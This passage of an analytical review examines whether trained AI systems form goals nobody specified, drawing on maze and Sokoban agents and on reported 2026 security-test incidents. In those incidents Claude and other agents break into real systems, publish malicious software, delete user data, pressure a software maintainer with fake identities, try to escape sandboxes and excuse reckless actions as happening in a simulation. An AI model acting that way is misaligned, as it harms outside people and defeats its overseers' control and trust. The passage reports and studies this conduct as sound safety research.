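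They also argue that even when a system has an internal objective, knowing it may reveal little about how the system will behave. In their example, a hospital's software uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation and a second network to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The software meets the definition of an optimiser because it searches by an explicit score. If it considers more and more plans, it will find ones that happen to fool the second network, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all future operations.

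The example shows that a system can store an objective without strategically pursuing it in the outside world. Hubinger and colleagues had already said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. But a hospital that never operates is still a worrying outcome, and nobody specified it.

Belrose and Pope compare the search for a network's true goal to a dispute about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, which look to it like small black dots, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there must be a fact about whether it is aiming at flies or at dots. Belrose and Pope disagree, and argue that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They think AI developers have the same kind of task, which is easier than giving a system a particular true goal.

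That works while the situations stay the same. But in a maze with a blue door and a red object, an agent has to go one way or the other, whether or not there is a fact about what it was aiming at before. So the red-door problem still arises for as-if goals. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI that wants to help and one with stranger drives that usually coincide with helping will act alike in typical cases, so only unusual cases can distinguish them.

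### The evolution analogy

The best-known example of this kind of mismatch is human beings. Evolution selected organisms roughly by how well they spread their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, follow inherited rules of thumb, but people plan for things such as food, love and comfort, and many choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can happen, but they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

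Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution differs in structure from AI training. Evolution shapes the brain's learning process, the brain then learns for a lifetime, and most of what it learned is lost at death. Developers, by contrast, adjust a model's weights directly. Even at a cautious two updates a second, a brain makes over a billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Pope also argued that modern people do not resemble a trained system placed in a new environment. They learned their values in the modern world, so they are more like a second system trained on different data.

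This second point weakens the comparison with the red-door maze but doesn't invalidate it. Evolution shaped the inborn responses from which people learn, such as pain and hunger, and these have changed little since the Stone Age. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's more general rule that people should stop citing an event once they understand the mechanism behind it, if that mechanism doesn't apply to AI. This rule would exclude most historical comparisons.

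Yudkowsky and Soares put the analogy at the centre of their book, which set off a new round of criticism. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they offer an extended metaphor instead of a testable theory. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding instead. Breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the traits they reward, and over thousands of years they produced animals that hardly ever attack people unprompted. The post adds that training has advantages over breeding, since it doesn't depend on lucky mutations and can give a model detailed concepts of what people want, which a genome doesn't contain.

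Dog breeding suggests that selection doesn't always go wrong. But the post concedes that a model can understand what its developers want without being motivated by it, and that nobody knows what a superintelligent dog would do. Premise 4 claims only that training *can* produce the wrong goal, and one example is enough to support that. The analogy can't be used to estimate how often this will happen, because it rests on only two cases, evolution and dog breeding, which had different outcomes.

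### Motives that survive training

Since late 2025, some proponents have restated the argument in a form that doesn't depend on internal search. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a "motivation" as a way to predict a model's behaviour, so a motivation in this sense is an as-if goal. Training strengthens a motivation to the extent that it selects for the behaviour the motivation causes.

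A model might earn reward for each software test its code passes, plus a score from a second model that grades the code. If some tests contain mistakes, a model that tries to write correct code will fail them and earn less than one that writes whatever passes. So when the reward is flawed, training favours something other than the intended motivation.

Several different motivations would earn a model the maximum reward. The model could pursue reward itself, or more generally whatever keeps its present tendencies in use. It could pursue some distant goal and treat high scores as a means to it. It could also have a collection of narrow drives, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the same classification in *Fitness-Seekers* in January 2026.

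Training alone doesn't determine whether a model develops general motivations or narrow drives. General motivations have an advantage in varied training, because a model with only narrow drives will have none that suits a new task, while a model with a general motivation to score well can start at once. This matches the toy model's conclusion about novelty. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one drive for each may be enough.

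*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists a bias toward speed among the general biases of the training process, separate from reward. This bias works against long chains of reasoning about distant goals. A comment on the post suggests that slowness matters only if it lowers the reward. It would for a driverless car, since one that reasons about its long-term goals before braking may hit a child.

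According to the post, real models will probably also fall short of the maximum. During training, models often never try the behaviour that would earn the most reward, and much of what they learned from human text survives reinforcement learning. Developers also test models before release and retrain those that behave badly, which works better against models that openly pursue reward than against models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

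A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account leaves out how a model's motivations might change when the model reflects on them. It also stresses that motivations that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results once the model is in use.

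## Evidence from agents trained in games and mazes

Researchers can test claims about learned motivations directly in small networks. They can train hundreds of these networks with little compute, put them in situations that training never covered, and read or edit their internal activity. Such experiments can show that training sometimes produces a plan, a belief or a goal, but not that every competent system must contain a goal (premise 2).

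### Plans in a network that nobody built to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box stands on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that had learned to solve these puzzles on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network was given no model of the game or search procedure, and learned from reward alone over 250 million moves.

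Its architecture did help. The network carries information from one move to the next, runs three rounds of computation before each move, and stores its activity in layers laid out like the board. It therefore has both memory and time to compute, which Hubinger and colleagues had expected to favour learned search.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would represent, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each value is up, down, left, right or never. They trained linear probes to read these values from the network's activity at that square, and the probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the values form a map of routes that mostly lead from boxes to targets. The routes grow from both ends, several at a time, and the network sometimes drops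 one that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five time steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the map predicted the agent's later actions with steadily increasing accuracy.

A plan that probes can read from the agent's activity might still have no effect on its moves, so the researchers edited the plan. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route, counting rotations and reflections. They added the activity pattern that the probes associated with "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

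| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore uses the plan to choose its moves. But the edits changed only the route, and after a successful edit the agent still put every box on a target. Bush and colleagues found a plan but did not isolate an objective behind it.

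In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of the same design builds its plan. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means roughly that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41.3%.

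Some weights start the plan by marking a short piece of path beside boxes and targets. Other weights extend each piece one square at a time, straight ahead if possible and otherwise around a corner. Obstacles put negative numbers into a path, and the extending weights carry these back along it, gradually erasing dead ends so that another route can replace them. Where two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks that they trained separately. When they multiplied the extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 puzzle.

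Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. They regard the numbers in the path channels as a learned score that differs from the training reward. The designers' reward weighs solving the puzzle against saving moves by deducting 0.1 for every move, but the learned score does not fall as a path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths only because the shorter one reaches the box first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one.

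The Sokoban experiments are good evidence that training can produce a search procedure that nobody programmed, which removes one doubt about premise 3. The evidence for a separate objective is weaker, because the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score. The goal of getting boxes onto targets is encoded in the weights that start paths at target squares, rather than stored separately like the temperature setting on a thermostat. Anyone who accepts indirect encoding can call that a represented goal, but the designers trained for that goal, though they did not specify how the network handles penalties. The experiments also don't test action under uncertainty, because a Sokoban player sees the whole board and every move has a predictable result.

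### Beliefs that match ideal reasoning

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) used 14 kinds of task, each with a quantity that was hidden from the network and changed from one round to the next. In ten of them, the network only had to predict what it would observe. In the other four, it chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. A round lasted 20 steps, so the network had to learn about each new pair of machines quickly, and sometimes had to try the one that looked worse.

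The ideal way to reason in such tasks is known. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After h heads and t tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), so two heads and one tail give 3/5. This depends only on the two counts, so a reasoner can forget the order of the tosses. With two machines that either pay or don't, a reasoner needs to remember only four counts, the wins and losses on each machine.

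The trained networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal reasoner. To compare their internal states, the researchers trained one translator from the network's memory to the ideal reasoner's counts and another in the opposite direction. When they translated the memory into counts and let the ideal reasoner continue, the results hardly changed. When they translated counts into memory and let the network continue, its output was sometimes noticeably different, probably because the network stores heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, although the order is irrelevant to the task.

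Even untrained networks often had memories that translated well into counts, because random weights can preserve a record of every input. Similar states are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and much of the evidence has to come from the close match in behaviour. Theory had predicted that match. According to *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), training across many tasks approximates the average over possibilities a Bayesian reasoner would calculate, so a network's memory should come to hold the statistics it needs to predict what happens next.

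*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison on a wider range of tasks, including the tiger problem and a version in which the tiger moves between the doors. Ordinary networks could reach the best policy without forming compact Bayesian beliefs. Networks with an extra component trained to predict the next observation and reward came closer to forming such beliefs.

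The difference mattered most when agents had to give up immediate reward to get information. In one task, one machine out of ten pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh machine never pays more than 1, but its payout identifies the machine that pays 5. For example, a payout of 0.3 means the third machine. Using the eleventh machine once gives up a little reward on that turn but lets the agent earn 5 on every later turn. In tasks that required agents to seek out information this way, only the networks with the predictive component learned the best policy.

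These experiments come closer than any in Sokoban to the situation in the original argument, but they reveal beliefs, not goals. An agent trained to pick the slot machine that pays *less* would find the counts for the two machines just as useful. A compiled policy could turn those counts into a choice, and even the ideal player in Mikulik and colleagues' experiment relies on values worked out in advance. Kuo and colleagues' design separates holding beliefs from choosing actions. Reward trains only the part that chooses actions, while the part that holds beliefs learns by predicting, although reward is one of the things it predicts. These results fit premise 1 but give no evidence for or against premise 2, and none of the four kinds of unspecified goal appears in them.

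A network can also represent a goal that belongs to another agent. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned from recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The recordings did not label the subgoal behind each action, but linear probes could read the recorded agent's subgoals from the network's deeper layers. If the network then acted by continuing the recordings, an inferred subgoal might well start to guide its own moves, as Hubinger and colleagues suspected of networks that predict people. The probing results don't establish that this happens.

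### The coin and the keys

The first experiments to show agents learning a substitute for the intended goal focused mainly on behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on video games with 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agents saw the game's screen and had no memory, so the experiments did not test how an agent copes with hidden information. In CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

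Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level.

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem (89% of 102 runs). It would be harsh to call this the wrong goal, since the training reward had never distinguished colour from shape. This result is closer to an unwritten trade-off than the coin result is.

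In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening each one used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display at the top of the screen. GPT-OSS-20B's detours for useless keys look similar, but that model had detailed instructions about keys, while this agent had only its training.

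The agent learned to collect keys as a subgoal and, in the test levels, kept collecting them when doing so no longer served the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version of the game to explain why training doesn't prevent this. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues keys for their own sake still ends up opening chests, so it does nearly as well as one that pursues only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, its long detours to collect extra keys distinguish it from the other agent. Training only on levels of the first kind therefore does little to favour one agent over the other.

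Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if pursuit of some reward explains the agent's path better than a set of fixed reactions does. They checked this criterion on artificial paths through a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The criterion tests whether an agent behaves as if it had a goal, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

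One of their measurements examined the agent's internals. Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and from which the actor learns. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then altered the game so that the agent could run through the final wall. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

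The network thus contained an explicit score for situations, and the score was wrong, but the agent's moves did not follow it. An engineer who took that score for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. On the represented-goal account, the score was therefore not the agent's goal. The coin and key results support premise 4 for as-if goals, but Langosco and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

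### Preferences that training left open

Each of these experiments gave an agent one or two informative choices, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gave its agents hundreds. The agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes towards a target object, such as a red cross. They gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other move. There were 12 possible goals, combining three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The agents saw an image of the whole maze at each step and had no memory.

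The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for three million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another three million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This gave them 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the tests they added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair 100 times, in different mazes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either.

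Training had rewarded these agents for reaching one object at a time. It had never rewarded a choice between, say, a blue ring and a green plus, so the agents could have dithered or chosen at random. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two objects have equal scores, the agent is equally likely to go to either, and if the scores differ by 2, it goes to the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct in 89.7% of cases, against 50% for a coin toss. This figure excludes near-ties and covers nearly 300 agents, including another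 190 that the researchers had trained with a second, unrewarded object in some of the mazes.

The preferences followed several patterns:

- Shape generally counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest pull, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things, but one trained on a red diamond did the opposite.
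- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds.
- A feature shared by both goals grew stronger and held back the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

On the as-if account, these results strongly support premise 3. The designers specified one object per stage, and training produced an ordering of 24 objects. Much of that ordering consists of trade-offs the designers did not specify, such as how much redness makes up for the wrong shape. An agent that heads for any cross has also acquired a stand-in for the red cross its designers intended. The lasting attraction to blue diamonds is an odd case, because the designers did specify that goal and then stopped rewarding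 it. Nothing in the results looks like a new final goal.

### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model that they call *latent policy gradients*. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what people do observe. The model gives each agent ten of them, one for each feature, in a list w. An object's features form a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value to the agent, and the probability that the agent reaches it when it is the only object in the maze, are

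v = φ · Sw and P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

S is a table that determines how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. The model imitates a stage of training by adjusting w in small steps to increase

J = P + τ × h(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second term, whose size depends on τ, keeps the probability below 1, since real agents sometimes fail. J is highest when v = 1/τ. The researchers' best estimate of τ was 0.698, which gives v = 1.43 and a success rate of about 81%. They use the same S and τ for all agents, so only the training history distinguishes one agent from another.

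The arithmetic is simple if we assume no spill-over, equal learning speeds, starting values of zero and τ = 0.5. Each stage then continues until its goal is worth 2, and splits the change equally between the goal's two features.

| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
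| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

After training on a blue diamond, the red cross is worth 0, so the second stage adds 1 each to red and cross and leaves blue and diamond unchanged, which is why old goals persist. After training on a red diamond, the red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. The second stage adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross, so cross ends up with 0.5. In this simplified version, the agent in the third row values a red diamond at 2.5 and a red cross at 2, so it would still favour its old goal over the one it trained on last.

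The fitted table S accounts for the differences between features. If the values start from zero, about two thirds of the value of a red cross goes to its shape, but slightly more than half of the value of a red diamond goes to its colour.

The model has 57 fitted numbers shared by 298 agents, each with 4.8 million weights. It correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when the researchers excluded runs in which an agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% on the first measure, so earlier training matters too. One that used both stages but not their order scored 87.1%, so the order adds little overall. When the researchers fitted the model to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict those with two, its average error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely.

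A goal that designers did not specify can therefore be predictable, at least in a setting this simple. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. The strong effect of shape probably reflects the type of network. Their model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals.

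### Attractions or goals

A sceptic can accept all these results and deny that the agents have goals in any demanding sense. Suppose a network responds to each feature with a certain strength and steers towards the one it responds to most strongly. Its choices will be consistent, just as a moth that always flies to the brighter of two lamps will never prefer lamp A to B, B to C and C to A. Nobody exploited these agents for circular preferences, so the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes can't explain why they had so few. Comparing everything on a single scale of attraction would explain it, so a sceptic should also expect the figure of 89.7%.

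Brown and Young's model fits this reading well. They note that it strongly resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which psychologists use to explain an effect called blocking. If an animal has learned that a light signals food, and a bell then always sounds with the light, the animal learns little about the bell. This explanation doesn't require the animal to plan. The red diamond limits learning about the cross in the same way.

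These agents find their way round walls to their preferred object in mazes they have never seen. Two mechanisms could produce the same choices. The route-finding part of the network may use the strength of the agent's attraction to a feature, such as a colour, to determine where to go. That strength would then encode a target and help to select actions, which would make it a represented goal, though one about as minimal as a thermostat's. Alternatively, the network may have learned a separate set of reactions for each combination of features and walls, in which case nothing in it would represent a goal in this way.

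Researchers could test whether the network stores what to approach separately from how to get there by editing it. They could look for activity that tracks how attractive crosses are, turn it down, and see whether the agent then goes just as efficiently to the other object. If it did, that would show that the two are stored separately. If every edit that weakened the attraction also made the agent run into walls, the sceptic's reading would become more plausible. Bush and colleagues' edits to Sokoban plans show that such experiments are feasible, and Brown and Young mention a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues that found motivational circuits in a maze-solving network.

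Researchers could also test an agent with a new obstacle. They could first use mazes without crosses to teach it that keys open doors, then lock a cross behind a door. An agent that plans with the cross as a goal should fetch the key without further training, because the key has become a subgoal, while one that is only attracted to crosses should press up against the door. A failure to fetch the key would be hard to interpret, since the agent might have the goal but plan too poorly to see what the key is for.

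Hiding the object would make the experiment more relevant to the argument about uncertainty. If a cross disappears behind a screen, an agent attracted only to visible features would no longer be drawn to it, whereas an agent with a stored goal could go and look for it. This test would not work on Brown and Young's agents, because they have no memory and always see the whole maze.

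## Evidence from language model agents

Language model agents are closer to the machine in the original argument than Brown and Young's maze agents are, because they can work for hours in environments they only partly observe. In 2026, several of them broke into computer systems unrelated to their tasks, so researchers could search long records of real misconduct for goals that nobody had assigned.

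### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The models were told that they had no internet access but were given no limits on where to look. A configuration mistake gave them access anyway. The incidents comprised seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. The models had nobody to ask, so they had to decide for themselves whether the systems they found were part of the exercise or belonged to someone else.

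Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on the real internet so that the fictional company would install it. Real systems installed it instead, and the model then got into a security company's database. It had spent much of the run trying to open the accounts it needed, and for a while looked for money to help do so. Getting money was a subgoal, as it was for Omohundro's chess robot, and anyone who knew the assigned goal and the obstacles could see why.

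The other incidents were less elaborate. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, mistook it for the target, and copied and deleted user data. After the test environment switched off its target, an unreleased research model searched for another, broke into a third party's system, and stopped once it recognised the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it also gained access to a third party's system.

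Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already described three of the incidents in July. It reported no evidence of a model pursuing "a goal of its own" and treated the break-ins as closer to an operational failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for parts of a simulation, arguably with good reason. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. In the new assessment, it blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to finish its task even though this could do harm. Anthropic still found no "goals beyond the assigned task".

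### Rerunning a transcript with altered evidence

As with a driverless car's braking, behaviour alone doesn't show whether these break-ins result from a model's beliefs or from the trade-offs it makes. A model that attacks a stranger's system may wrongly judge that the system is fake, or it may judge that the system could well be real but give little weight to the harm.

Anthropic tried to separate these explanations by testing how the same policy behaved when the evidence in a transcript was changed. The researchers copied a run's history up to a chosen point and altered something in it, for instance by adding signs that a website was genuine. They then let the model continue from there many times and counted how often it took the harmful step. In some experiments, a second model simulated the replies from outside.

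When researchers added signs of reality just before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the software, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations whether they added signs of reality, signs of a simulation or nothing. If the model had been weighing expected harm, such a large change in belief should have affected its actions, unless it gave very little weight to harm to strangers.

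When the researchers added a blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. These results are consistent with the model accepting a high risk of harming strangers but not a near-certainty of it, a threshold nobody had given it.

Another experiment suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped in 90% of continuations. When one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns, in 40%. If the model weighed flags against harm in a fixed way, that weighting would not change within three turns. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues largely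 because it has already been acting that way.

The model's stated beliefs are also hard to interpret. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result from the incident in isolation judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. Its instructions gave it a reason to expect a simulation. But even if they justified starting with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the internet was real, ten later independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would raise that chance to about one half.

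Over more than 1,800 actions, Mythos 5 mostly became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might have real-world effects. When researchers paused the transcript and asked, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the software. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 2% or less when challenged, without any new evidence.

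In the tiger problem, the reward for opening a door does not affect what a growl indicates, but here the assigned task seems to have influenced the model's estimate of where it was. An observer who takes the model's stated beliefs at face value and infers its goal from its actions could therefore get the goal wrong. The model's internal activity offers only a weak check on those stated beliefs. At 44 of the 234 points where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced text suggesting that the internet was real, but the tool sometimes invents things.

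The reruns have weaknesses too. The altered histories still contain the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more of it, and the edits and simulated replies may be unconvincing. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the results.

### When the models could stop

A model should drop a subgoal when the reason for it is gone, and some of the reruns tested this. The researchers told the unreleased model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model quit within four turns in every continuation that started from the point where its target went down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to leave eight times in the original run. A model that broke into systems for satisfaction, or as an end in itself, would have had no reason to leave, so this is good evidence that neither model had a new final goal.

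This is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model learned a proxy for the goal its developers intended. Developers want a model to complete tasks within limits, but a training score may reflect only whether the model completed them. A model that had learned to pursue whatever scores well would also leave if promised that leaving would not lower its score.

Anthropic found some support for this explanation in its training records. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct by saying that its environment was simulated, as it was in training. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic had also omitted some tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle from the final version's training. On a scale for biased reasoning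 from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8. But biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

Opus 4.7 seems more likely to have misunderstood its assigned goal than to have replaced it. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged the company's participation. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model engaged with the company's system. A notice forbidding access cut the share of continuations in which it did so from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

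All these findings come from Anthropic, the company that trained the models. It has agreed to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, covers a different subject. It examines part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.

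### Replications and a separate incident

To find out how typical the misconduct was, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because a second model ran each exercise and tried to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also treated its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake, which was correct in these simulations.

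The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for a flag exercise, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

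Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran this incident with up to 16 changes to the model's notes, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. With about four changes, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it kept attacking in every continuation they observed. When the researchers also added a section to the notes that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 continuations. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would do real harm.

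Premise 1 suggests that such a gap is possible, since a correct belief about harm doesn't determine what to do about it. The gap doesn't show that the model has a further goal that favours the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to complete the assigned task, though they say its motive is difficult to analyse. They also suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model's answers and actions may reflect two sets of habits rather than a single goal.

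The AISI researchers then put eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. The table compares the results for four Claude models with those from two of Anthropic's simulations. One is the flag exercise, and the other is a set of coding tasks that a model cannot finish without testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider in AISI's exercises |
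|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of AISI's exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the replies it was getting were made up.

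The newer Claude models did better, but perhaps because they recognised that the exercises were testing their conduct. They raised that possibility in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of AISI's exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement is genuine. When the models held back, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles. A model that holds back only because of practical obstacles may attack more often as its skills improve.

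Agents also pursue tasks too far in less dramatic ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal. Getting past a restriction to finish a task is a subgoal, and how readily a model does it reflects another trade-off that its instructions left open.

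### Consistent preferences

A model's conduct during a task reveals little about what it would choose if nobody had given it one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models directly. They described two outcomes at a time and made the model pick the one it preferred, with each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome a score with an average μ and a variance σ², chosen so that

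P(A rather than B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

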